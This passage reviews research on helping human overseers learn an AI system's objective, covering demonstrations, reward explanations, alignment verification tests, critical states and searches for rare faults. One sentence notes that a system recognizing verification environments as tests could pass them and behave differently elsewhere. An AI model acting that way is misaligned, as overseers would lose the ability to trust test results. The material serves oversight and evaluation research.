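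Prior expectations also mattered more than the size of the task. The recycling robot had about 80,000 possible situations, yet many people found it intuitive. Several had the most trouble with a robot that had only 400 possible situations. It went to the nearest odd-numbered door and sometimes drove backwards. Someone who assumes that robots drive forwards may not think to ask for an example that shows otherwise, but a system that knows the policy can include one. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) later extended interactive teaching to a physical robot and found advantages in combining virtual and physical training.

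### Measuring what an overseer has learned

All these robot studies test people on situations that weren't in the lesson, because people could repeat what the robot did in a demonstration from memory alone. The choice of test situations can determine which lesson appears best. In the 2022 study, the earlier method would have appeared better if the test had used only easy grids, and surprising demonstrations would have if it had used only hard ones.

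Lee and colleagues estimate a test's difficulty from the proportion of a person's possible beliefs that lead to the right answer. Suppose an overseer knows only that the penalty for mud is somewhere between zero and ten steps. If the robot takes a two-step detour around the mud, any penalty above two leads to the right prediction, and those penalties make up 80% of the range. If the robot drives through the mud instead of making a four-step detour, only penalties below four lead to the right prediction, so that test is harder. In the 2022 study, people got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, so the measure works well for these robots. Still, none of the groups in the 2021 or 2022 studies averaged above 50% on hard tests.

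Scoring matters too. The 2021 and 2022 studies marked each route as right or wrong, which treats all mistakes as equal. The 2024 study used regret, which is how much lower the overseer's predicted route scores than the route the robot takes. An overseer who expects the delivery robot to take the ten-step way round one patch of mud, when it drives through, has a regret of only 1. If there were three patches on the direct route, the robot would take the way round, which scores −10. An overseer who expected it to drive through, which scores −15, would have a regret of 5.

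Regret is a good measure of how well someone has learned the robot's reward function, but it scores each mistake by the reward lost under that function. If the mud is really a neighbour's flower bed, the first mistake is much more serious. The overseer approves the robot because she expects it to go round, and it drives over the flowers. Her regret is still only 1, because the reward function penalizes driving over the flower bed no more than driving over mud. When a system's objective may differ from the intended one, a test of its overseer should also score her mistakes by the intended objective.

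The timing of tests is the least studied part of measurement. Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of the lesson, but an overseer may need to use the lesson weeks later. Narayan retested people about a day later, but the groups were too small to show whether people retain one kind of lesson better than another.

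## When do overseers need words or new concepts as well as examples?

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, participants already had the list of features, so they had to learn only the weights from the demonstrations. A real overseer may not have such a list. If the delivery robot is really avoiding a staircase beside the mud, she won't learn that from more demonstrations at the same spot. She needs someone to mention the stairs, or examples that let her discover them.

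### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner who sees only some of the features that matter, or only certain combinations of them. They measure how badly she can do even if, as far as she can tell, she matches the teacher's behaviour perfectly.

They first scale the true weights w so that their squares add up to 1. The teaching risk is then

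ρ = max of w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

where A is the learner's view, a matrix that turns the true features into the ones she sees, and v is a change in the true features. The condition Av = 0 means that she can't see the change. The teaching risk is therefore the largest difference in reward that a change of size 1 can make without her noticing.

On grids without charging stations, the delivery robot's reward is −3 for a patch of mud and −1 for a step. Dividing both weights by √10 gives −0.95 and −0.32. The teaching risk is 0.95 for an overseer who counts steps but has never thought about mud, 0.32 for one who knows about mud but ignores steps, and zero for one who knows about both.

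If two routes look the same to the learner, their true rewards differ by at most ρ times the distance between their feature totals. Suppose the robot takes an eight-step route around the mud, and the overseer who only counts steps predicts another eight-step route that crosses two patches. The totals differ by two patches of mud, so the limit is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, which is 6 points on the original scale. The robot's route scores −8 and the predicted one −14, so the error equals the limit.

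Haug and colleagues also prove a version for learners who match the teacher only approximately:

difference in true reward < ε/σ + ρD

Here ε limits how far the learner's behaviour is from the teacher's in the features she sees. The term σ is the smallest size that a visible change of size 1 can have in her view, and D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they don't change ρ. Reducing ρ requires changing what the learner sees.

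This is a worst case, and the paper's simulated learners often did well even when the teaching risk was high. An overseer who has never thought about mud is also at no disadvantage on grids without it.

Sometimes the robot's behaviour shows the overseer that she is missing a feature. A robot that takes eight steps instead of six looks wasteful to an overseer who only counts steps. Haug and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, the best policy always looks imperfect to a learner whose teaching risk is above zero, whatever weights she gives to the features she knows. An unexplained detour is therefore a reason to ask what else might matter before concluding that the robot made a mistake. But the condition fails when two features always occur together. If every patch of mud has a staircase beside it, an overseer who knows about mud can explain every detour without noticing that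 the stairs might matter too.

A teacher who can't change what the learner sees may do better by not showing the best behaviour. In one example, an agent moves along five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, and the learner can tell only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best policy goes to the right-hand end, but to this learner a policy that goes to the left-hand end looks identical. If the teacher instead moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner's worst mistake is to do the same on the left, which loses much less reward than going to the left-hand end. Someone explaining an existing system can't change its behaviour, so they have to teach the feature the learner is missing.

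For a human learner, Haug and colleagues say, this could mean making her aware that a certain quantity matters. Their algorithm picks the feature that lowers the teaching risk most, then repeats. With all three of the delivery robot's features in play, the risks are:

| What the overseer knows about | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Steps | 0.98 |
| Steps and mud | 0.74 |
| Steps and recharging | 0.64 |
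| Steps, mud and recharging | 0 |

The algorithm would teach her about recharging first. That could be the wrong order if she will rarely see a charging station, because the teaching risk doesn't depend on how often a feature comes up.

In 100 simulations on random 20×20 grids, the algorithm taught programs much better than choosing features at random. It did almost as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's response to every possible feature. But the teacher had to know the true weights and exactly which features the learner could see. It is hard to find out which features a person can see, because she can't list the ones that haven't occurred to her.

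### Stating the reward

If the teacher can name features, she could also state their weights and skip the demonstrations. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward function, including stating it directly. Direct statements worked well whether the reward function had few features or many, but people reported a higher workload when they received all or nearly all of the information. Abstraction, which groups related features, was the next most effective approach. For example, mud, gravel and long grass might be grouped as "rough ground". Abstraction was also associated with a lower workload when there were many features.

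In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) measured how the detail lost through grouping affects people's understanding. They gave each square of a 5×5 grid a reward between −1 and 1, and showed people heat maps that merged the squares into one to eight regions. People then ranked features by importance and tried to draw the best path from one square to another. The best possible path scored 1 and the worst scored 0.

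The researchers calculated each map's distortion, the average squared error in the rewards a person could read from it. Among the 45 people whose answers they analysed, the fitted line for path scores fell from about 1 with no distortion to about 0.58 with a distortion of 0.2. Workload rose with the amount of detail in the map (p < 0.001). Maps that grouped squares by column, regardless of reward, had more distortion than equally detailed maps that grouped them by reward. An overseer who hears about the wrong groups of features can therefore put in just as much effort and learn less.

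In a second experiment with 47 people, the reward depended on the colour of samples that an agent collected. People again ranked features better when the explanation had less distortion, but they didn't draw significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the more complicated pictures were the reason. A statistical analysis in *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) gives a reason to expect such gaps. It found two components in several measures of agreement between people and systems, one for features and weights and the other for policies, so an overseer can know what a robot is optimizing and still mispredict where it will go.

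Combining words with examples may help with both. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) studied contrastive explanations, which compare a robot's choice with an alternative. For the delivery robot, one might read: "The direct route is two steps shorter, but it crosses a patch of mud, which is penalized as much as three steps." This identifies both features and does the arithmetic for the overseer. Their work suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numerical reward function.

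*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports a similar result for a simple strategy game. The 124 participants tried to understand an agent using pictures of what it was focusing on, bars showing which kinds of reward it expected, both, or neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. This doesn't show that having both is better than having the bars alone, which would need a direct comparison.

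### When words beat demonstrations

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared words and demonstrations directly. Participants played an online game in pairs, in which one player collected shapes that each gained or lost a point. The other player could see the values and taught the first between rounds, either by typing messages or by replaying the round. The shapes varied in colour, outline and fill. A shape's value depended on only one of these features in the simplest version and on a combination in harder versions, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

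After ten rounds, the learners in 208 pairs said what each of the eight kinds of shape was worth. Those taught in words did better overall (p < 0.0001), and their advantage grew with the complexity of the rule (p < 0.001). In the fitted model, words multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rule and 3.6 for the hardest. Learners who only saw demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.045).

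A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the colours, outlines and fills from some of the teachers, who could still see where each shape was and whether it was good or bad. Demonstrations worked as well as before. Written teaching worked much worse, because teachers had to describe individual objects, as in "top left the top 2 are negative". Even with the simplest rule, pairs who relied on these descriptions scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations. Words worked better than demonstrations only when the teacher could refer to the features the learner needed.

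This comparison with words may understate what demonstrations can do. In the second experiment, 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so most teachers were just playing well rather than choosing moves to teach. An overseer who watches a system at work sees something similar, but carefully chosen demonstrations might have compared better with words. The game tested yes-or-no rules, and a trade-off such as "one patch of mud is as bad as three steps" may be easier to put into words than a combination of colours and outlines.

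Describing an objective in words has a disadvantage that didn't arise in this game, where the teachers knew the true values. When a system has learned its behaviour, any stated objective is somebody's hypothesis and may be false. If an overseer is told that the delivery robot always avoids mud, a single demonstration of it driving through mud is enough to correct her.

### Naming the uncertain feature

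A robot can also use words to direct a person's attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this by having people teach a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The arm had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. A teacher who cares about the distance to the laptop will usually keep it fairly constant between demonstrations, so the method looks for features that vary a lot and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

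Twelve people each taught the robot in three ways. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first performed a rollout, a run of the task as it currently understood it. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure of, saying for instance that it was "uncertain how to handle" the distance to the laptop. Merker and colleagues chose the feature in advance, so the robot always named the right one.

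The main measure was the change in a score for how well the robot's learned reward picked out good movements, on a scale where the best and worst available movements are 1 apart. The score rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.016 after rollouts and by 0.018 after plain requests. The differences between explanations and each alternative were small but statistically significant (p < 0.001).

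Most of that difference came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, the learning program gave the named feature more weight, on the assumption that the person had concentrated on it. Without that adjustment, the robot's reward got worse after explanations too, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people gave better demonstrations after an explanation, but the robot could make better use of them because the explanation had identified the relevant feature.

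The participants' accounts matter more for overseers. After an explanation, nearly everyone reported emphasizing the named feature. After a rollout, people often picked the wrong feature, even though they had heard all four objectives beforehand and had just watched the robot get something wrong. Anyone diagnosing a faulty objective from behaviour alone could make the same mistake, and a longer list of possible features would make the task harder.

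Naming a feature still left people unsure what to do about it. Some took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop as a request to keep as far away as possible. Others took it as a request to show a safe working distance, and they moved closer than they had before. Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the name. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts and two preferred plain requests. One who liked rollouts said that "seeing the path the robot thought was best" made its flaws easier to correct.

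### Concepts that have no name

All these explanations use features that people already have words for, such as mud or the distance to a laptop. A system that learned its behaviour may rely on features they have no words for, and chess programs are a convenient place to look for these. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and had never seen a human game. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that such concepts can fade in the deeper layers of a network. Early layers of another grandmaster-level program encoded concepts like control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50% and 65%.

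Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people concepts that had no name (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that were stronger along its chosen line of play than along inferior lines. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and used the positions where this pattern held as examples of it.

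They then checked whether the examples could teach the concept to another program, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it less. The search for suitable students eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

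A second filter kept only concepts that could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's lines of play, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts.

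| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. But the gains are whole numbers, so with that mix of rises and falls, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32. The improvement is therefore less certain than reported, although it may still be more than chance.

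All four grandmasters had the same kind of lesson and there was no control group, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts. The later positions could have been easier, since the researchers divided them at random and each round had only about four per concept. The players may also have learned simply to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before taking the same final test, as the student program did.

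If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without words. Schut and colleagues describe one concept only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the black king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. A grandmaster called an idea from another position useful but "not natural". The grandmasters were among the best players in the world and could connect the examples to decades of experience. An overseer who knows less about a system's domain might see the examples only as a series of odd moves.

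The concepts also served a goal everyone already knew, which was winning. If a system's objective is in doubt, an overseer using this method would have to work out whether a newly learned concept is part of the objective or a means to it, and the examples alone may not be enough to tell.

The filters suit a project that aims to improve people's chess, where a concept that can't be taught is useless. For oversight, they could hide something important. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position. But any that influence the program's choices will keep doing so, even if an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn them from examples.

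## Which examples reveal misalignment most efficiently?

An overseer deciding whether to stop or correct a system may not need to learn its whole objective. If she knows what its makers intended, she can look for cases where it does something else. The most useful cases are those where the best action under the system's objective is much worse, by the intended standard, than another available action.

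Suppose again that the mud on the delivery robot's route is a neighbour's flower bed. The robot's makers wanted it to lose 7 points for each patch it crosses, but its reward function subtracts only 3. On grids with one patch, the two penalties lead to these choices:

| Extra steps to go round | Robot's choice | Intended choice | Intended reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Round | Round | 0 |
| 4 | Through | Round | 3 |
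| 6 | Through | Round | 1 |
| 8 | Through | Through | 0 |

A lesson about the robot's whole objective would include the two-step detour, but that example can't reveal the error because a robot with the right penalty would take the same detour. A single four-step example does reveal it. More patches make the mistake bigger. When there are three patches in a row and going around them takes ten extra steps, the robot drives through and loses 11 points by the intended reward.

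A selector can therefore score each starting situation s by

D(s) = V*(s) − V(s)

where V*(s) is the most intended reward that any policy could earn from s, and V(s) is the intended reward that the system earns. The selector shows situations where D(s) is above some threshold C, starting with the highest. D(s) is a form of regret, but it uses the intended reward instead of the robot's own.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies almost the same test to the levels of a game. It calls a level "C-distinguishing" if a policy optimal for the wrong goal could fall more than C short of the best score for the right one. The word "could" allows for ties. With two patches and a six-step detour, the robot loses 6 extra points on either route, so it may happen to take the detour and show nothing wrong.

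One serious disagreement proves that a system is misaligned, but it leaves much of the objective unknown. An overseer who has seen only the four-step example can't predict whether the robot would make a two-step detour. Proving that a system is aligned is harder, because the tester has to rule out every serious disagreement.

### Searching by regret

A selector with both reward functions can calculate D(s) without running the robot, but one with only the intended reward function has to run the robot in many situations and keep those where it loses the most. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies this kind of search as a way to train agents. In one task, a simulated mouse earns a point for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner loses points only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

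When the training mazes were chosen at random, about one in ten needed to have the cheese away from its usual place for the mouse to reliably learn the right goal. One in a hundred was enough when a program favoured mazes with high regret. The program replayed the mazes where the cheese had moved, so the mouse met them much more often than one time in a hundred.

The search could still fail if revealing mazes were so rare that the program seldom found one to replay. A version that also altered mazes overcame this, even when the supply contained no revealing mazes, but only if its alterations could move the cheese away from the corner. In a harder task with keys and chests, the program had to estimate the best possible score, and it used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in that maze. If the agent had never done well in a maze, its poor score there therefore looked close to the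 best possible. An overseer's search would have the same problem if nobody knew how well the system could have done.

### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a short set of questions that, like a driving test, can establish whether any robot is aligned. They count a robot as exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the tester's reward function.

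The test starts from the behavioural equivalence class of the intended policy, but it can't accept every reward function in that class. The all-zero reward belongs to it, and reward functions on its edge leave a robot indifferent between a right choice and a wrong one. Brown and colleagues therefore make the inequalities strict:

w′·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0

Here w′ is the robot's list of weights, a is any action that is best under the intended reward, and b is any action that isn't. μ again lists expected feature totals, but now under the intended policy. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the aligned reward polytope, a region with flat sides.

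Brown and colleagues proved that a robot with weights inside this region is aligned, provided it is rational (it always picks the best action under its own reward function) and its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the tester's. Some aligned robots have weights outside the region. For example, if two routes tie for best under the intended reward, a robot that always takes one of them is aligned, but it fails the test if it ranks the other below a bad route.

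The number of questions depends on what the robot can report. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of situations that one action can lead to.

| What the robot reports | Questions needed | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | 1 |
| The reward for a single situation or move | At most k | 3 |
| The total reward it expects from a situation or move | At most k(d + 1) | 6 |
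| Which of two routes it prefers | Depends on the environment | Depends on the grid |

Each reported reward gives one equation in the k unknown weights, so k independent reports are enough to determine them. The delivery robot might report −1 for a step over plain ground, −4 for a step onto mud and 2.5 for a step onto a charging station. The first report is the weight on steps, and subtracting it from the others gives weights of −3 for mud and 3.5 for recharging.

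Some robots can report only the total reward they expect from some point onwards, so the tester has to subtract what comes later. If the robot expects a total of −9 from the step onto the mud onwards, and −5 after that step, the step itself is worth −4. That takes two questions for each feature, or six in all. On ice, where a move could lead to either of two cells, the tester would have to ask about both, which makes three questions for each feature.

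When a robot states which of two routes it prefers, its answer gives an inequality on its reward weights instead of an equation. The tester chooses pairs of routes so that a robot that answers correctly must have weights inside the aligned reward polytope, the set of weights that count as aligned. Even with randomly generated routes, the number of comparisons needed to approximate this polytope grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required.

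All four kinds of question depend on truthful answers. A tester who doubts the answers has to watch what the robot does, but Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of observed actions can make her certain that it is aligned. For example, a robot that chooses partly at random and drives over the flowers 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing the same question 100 times in a row.

Assuming the robot is rational doesn't solve this, because any behaviour is rational under the all-zero reward. The tester could be certain if she could read the probability of every action in every situation, but only small environments have few enough situations to check.

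### Two questions on an island

Brown and colleagues illustrate the preference test with a robot on an island. By the tester's reward function, the robot should gain 50 points for reaching a green cell, where the run ends. It should lose 1 point for each white cell and 50 for each blue cell, which stands for water. The test consists of two questions, each offering a choice between two routes:

1. Would the robot rather finish at the green cell or visit more white cells?
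2. Would it rather visit white cells or blue ones?

A robot that gains more from wandering than from finishing fails the first question, and one that is indifferent to water fails the second. Any rational robot that answers both correctly is aligned on this island. The tester then knows that the robot's weights lead to routes she would approve of there, but she doesn't know the weights themselves. On another island, where a short swim saves a long walk, she might also have to ask how many white cells the robot would cross to avoid a blue one.

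### Two environments for every other environment

Brown and colleagues proved that tests in two specially built environments can, in principle, replace tests in all others that share the same situations and rewards, even if the available actions and their effects differ. Their tests, like Amin and Singh's, offer the robot gambles between the best situation and the worst.

The tester rescales the intended rewards so that the worst situation is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The tester then builds two environments where, in every other situation, the robot can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best situation or the worst. Suppose one situation is worth 0.6 and the tester allows an error of 0.05. In the first environment, the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best situation, so an aligned robot stays. In the second, the chance is 65%, so an aligned robot gambles. A robot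 that makes both choices must value the situation between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester sets the odds separately for each situation, so the same two environments can check all of them.

She can allow an error of up to ε(1 − γ)/2, where ε is the most total reward she is willing to lose and γ is the discount. With a discount of 0.9, allowing an error of 0.05 limits the loss to 1 point out of a possible 10. The allowed error shrinks as the discount approaches 1, so she also needs an upper limit on how far ahead the robot looks.

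Two environments are enough because the tester already knows which rewards she wants and only has to check whether the robot has them, whereas Amin and Singh had to discover the agent's rewards. But each of her two queries returns the robot's choice in every situation, so with 1,000 situations she reads nearly 2,000 choices. She also has to know the intended reward for every situation and be able to build any environment, including one where a robot can jump from a doorstep to the best or worst place in the world.

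The robot also has to be rational. Even a rational robot could pass by luck if it gives every situation the same reward, because it is then indifferent in both environments. The proof excludes this case by dividing by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero here.

A system that recognized the two environments as tests could pass them and behave differently elsewhere. For this reason, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes behavioural tests as filters. They show only how a model acts under test conditions.

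### When the tester can't write down her reward

Most people can't state their values as weights, so Brown and colleagues propose a program that estimates a person's weights by having her compare pairs of short drives. The program then builds a test from the same comparisons, leaving out those that are too close to call and those that the others imply.

The researchers tried this in a driving simulator with a simulated person, repeating the experiment ten times. The best tests correctly sorted every candidate reward function into aligned or misaligned, including one test with only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. Collecting more than 50 answers from the simulated person improved accuracy very little. The researchers counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the clear comparisons in a bank of over 1,000, and they didn't check how the candidates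 drove. The six-question test's perfect score therefore means that six answers predicted whether a candidate would agree with the simulated person on the rest of the clear comparisons.

A pilot with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Brown and colleagues supplied the preferences themselves, and 72% was the best result across the different thresholds for leaving out close comparisons. They also judged whether a candidate was aligned by whether a single drive looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", since a candidate that drives well in ordinary traffic may still behave badly in situations it rarely reaches. The pilot shows that the method can run on human answers, but it gives only a rough idea of how accurate the resulting tests would be.

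### Critical states

Another approach is to show an overseer the situations in which the system's choice matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a situation critical if

(value of the best action) − (average value of all actions) > t

where the values are the system's own estimates of future reward and t is a threshold. On an empty highway, a car loses little by drifting slightly to one side. When the vehicle in front brakes hard, almost every action except braking is disastrous, so that situation is critical.

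Huang and colleagues first studied how people react to mistakes in a set of critical states. They recruited 72 people through Mechanical Turk and divided them into six groups. Five groups saw a policy for the video game Pong through a few hand-picked situations, and the sixth only read that the policy wins 95% of the time. People trusted the policy much less if one of the situations showed it making a wrong move (p < 0.0001), but not significantly less if the set lacked an important situation or included an unimportant one. With about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but people found it easier to spot a bad move than an omission.

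The main study used two driving policies. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640, but the worse one also failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw each policy in either ten critical states, a one-minute drive, or random situations. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups didn't distinguish significantly between the policies. Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but the difference wasn't significant. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control overall, even from the worse policy. An overseer might therefore learn which of two policies is better and still rely too much on the worse one.

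The formula uses the system's own values, which is a weakness if the system's objective is wrong. By the delivery robot's values, driving over one flower bed is only 1 point better than a four-step detour, so the choice might not count as critical, even though it is 3 points worse under the intended reward. The overseer would have to notice that flower beds were missing from the critical states, and people in the Pong study tended to overlook omissions.

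Brown and colleagues avoid this by calculating critical states from the tester's reward function and asking what the robot would do in each one. On random grids, this took many more questions than their other methods because many situations are critical for the same reason. An adaptation of Set Cover Optimal Teaching needed fewer questions and almost never passed a misaligned robot. A third method used one question for each inequality of the aligned reward polytope. It needed the fewest questions but passed misaligned robots somewhat more often than the set-cover version.

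### Showing how two policies differ

Critical states can also hide the differences between two competent systems, because both may treat the same situations as important and act alike in them. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, look for disagreements instead. Their program runs one agent and checks at each step whether the other would act differently. If so, it simulates letting the second agent take over for a few steps, then compares the states the two agents reach. It ranks disagreements by the difference in value between those states, using both agents' estimates. A brief difference that leads back to the same place, such as overtaking on the left instead of the right, therefore ranks low.

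In the first experiment, 74 people watched pairs of agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 50,000 and 55,000. For all three pairs, people who saw moments where the agents disagreed picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw separate videos of each agent's critical moments. The separate videos made some people think the best agent was indecisive, because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

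A second experiment came closer to testing whether people can learn an objective. It asked 45 people about the priorities of simulated highway drivers, such as whether one gave more weight to speed or to keeping its distance. Seeing disagreements between the drivers helped significantly for one pair (p = 0.014). For the other pair, people did worse on one question, though not significantly. In the clips they saw, a driver that was supposed to keep its distance happened to have an empty lane, so it drove fast and looked less careful than it was.

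Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied a similar problem, which is how to show people whether an update has improved a system. They recruited 308 people through Prolific and kept the data from 280. Each person watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava, and corrected its moves. The system then chose a new policy from a small bank, picking the one that agreed best with the corrections. After each of five rounds, people in three of the groups saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep:

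- One group saw both policies on the board where they had given the corrections.
- Another saw them on a board picked at random.
- A third saw them on the board where their scores differed most.

A control group only read that the agent had changed, and received every update automatically.

In the control group, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score across 18 test boards. When an update made the agent worse on average, people who saw the board with the biggest difference kept the better policy 72.7% of the time. People who saw the original board did so 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. The difference between the two groups is large (p = 0.0002), although the p-value is somewhat too small because it treats every judgement as independent and some people made more than one.

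The original board was better for judging updates that improved the agent on that board. For those updates, 89.8% of the people who saw the agent there chose correctly, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the high-contrast board. People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration.

The selector had to know both policies and the scoring rule that people were supposed to apply to find the high-contrast board. More than a quarter of the judgements about harmful updates were still wrong. A single board may also mislead people, since an update that lowers the average score can still score much higher on the board where the scores differ most.

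### Rare faults

The simplest alternative to all these methods is to watch random cases. If a fault appears in a proportion p of cases, the chance of missing it in n random ones is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an overseer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If a fault appears in 1 of 1,000 cases, an overseer who checks cases at random needs to see 2,995 of them to have a 95% chance of encountering it. If she stopped after 1,000, she would have a 37% chance of missing it. Someone who already knows where the fault is can show it to her in one case.

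Partial knowledge of where the fault occurs also reduces the number of examples needed, though by less than full knowledge does. Suppose the selector knows only that the fault is confined to grids with flower beds, which make up a tenth of all grids. The fault appears in 1 of 100 of these grids, so a random sample of 299 of them is enough. If the selector can narrow the search to a hundredth of all grids, 29 are enough.

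*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find failures in fewer test runs, tried on a simulated humanoid that learned to stand without falling. A typical trained agent fell once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training. The researchers trained a program to predict which starting positions were risky, using records of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. Testing only the riskiest positions produced a fall after a median of 33 runs. In a driving simulator, the same approach found a crash in a median of 5 runs instead of 1,000.

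This works only if weaker versions of a system fail in ways related to how the final version fails. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the exact starting positions from which the humanoid had fallen in training. This usually found failures faster than random testing, but for one of five agents, none of the old positions caused a fall. An agent can learn to handle the cases it has failed on and still fail on others.

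A fall is a failure of skill that a program can easily recognize. To search for misalignment in the same way, the program would need a rule for recognizing an unwanted choice. The earlier versions would also have to share the final version's wrong objective, or at least make similar unwanted choices.

The same arithmetic applies to language models, which may answer so many requests that a one-in-a-million fault turns up every day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that even tests with realistic prompts stop giving precise estimates once a behaviour is rare enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that some requests produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. They altered copies of the models to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer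 by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues needed access to the models' internal activity and a program to recognize harmful answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes the simpler approach of directing extra runs to prompts that earlier tests covered only lightly. Both methods look for known kinds of failure, which is easier than searching for a hidden objective.

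### What each saving requires

Each method saves examples by using something that its selector or tester already knows.

| Method | Examples needed | What someone must know or be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 2,995 for a 1-in-1,000 fault | Recognize the fault |
| Showing a known fault | 1 | Say where the fault occurs |
| Preference test | 2 questions on the island | State the intended reward and all the features; rely on a rational robot and truthful answers |
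| Two-environment test | 2 environments, with a choice in every situation | State the intended reward, build any environment and read the whole policy of a rational robot |
| Critical states | 10 per driving policy | Read the system's estimates of value; judge which action is right |
| High-contrast board | 1 per update | Run both policies and score them by the intended rule |
| Guided search for falls | About 33 runs instead of 110,000 | Have records of weaker versions that fail in related ways |

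Much of the saving is in the overseer's time. If runs are cheap and a program can recognize the fault, the program can run thousands of random cases and show the overseer only the failures, so nobody has to know in advance where the fault is. Runs with a real car or patient are expensive or dangerous, so knowing where to look is much more useful.

The calculation for random cases also assumes that the overseer recognizes the fault whenever she sees it. If she notices it only half the time, she needs 5,990 random cases instead of 2,995. If she doesn't consider the behaviour a fault, as OpenAI's staff didn't when they first counted ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, reviewing more cases won't help.

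## Can people be shown what a language model is pursuing?

No experiment appears to have tested whether well-chosen examples can teach people a language model's objective, but researchers have studied parts of the problem. Teams of people have searched a model for an objective that others had trained into it, AI agents have searched for planted behaviours, and programs have inferred reward functions from models' replies.

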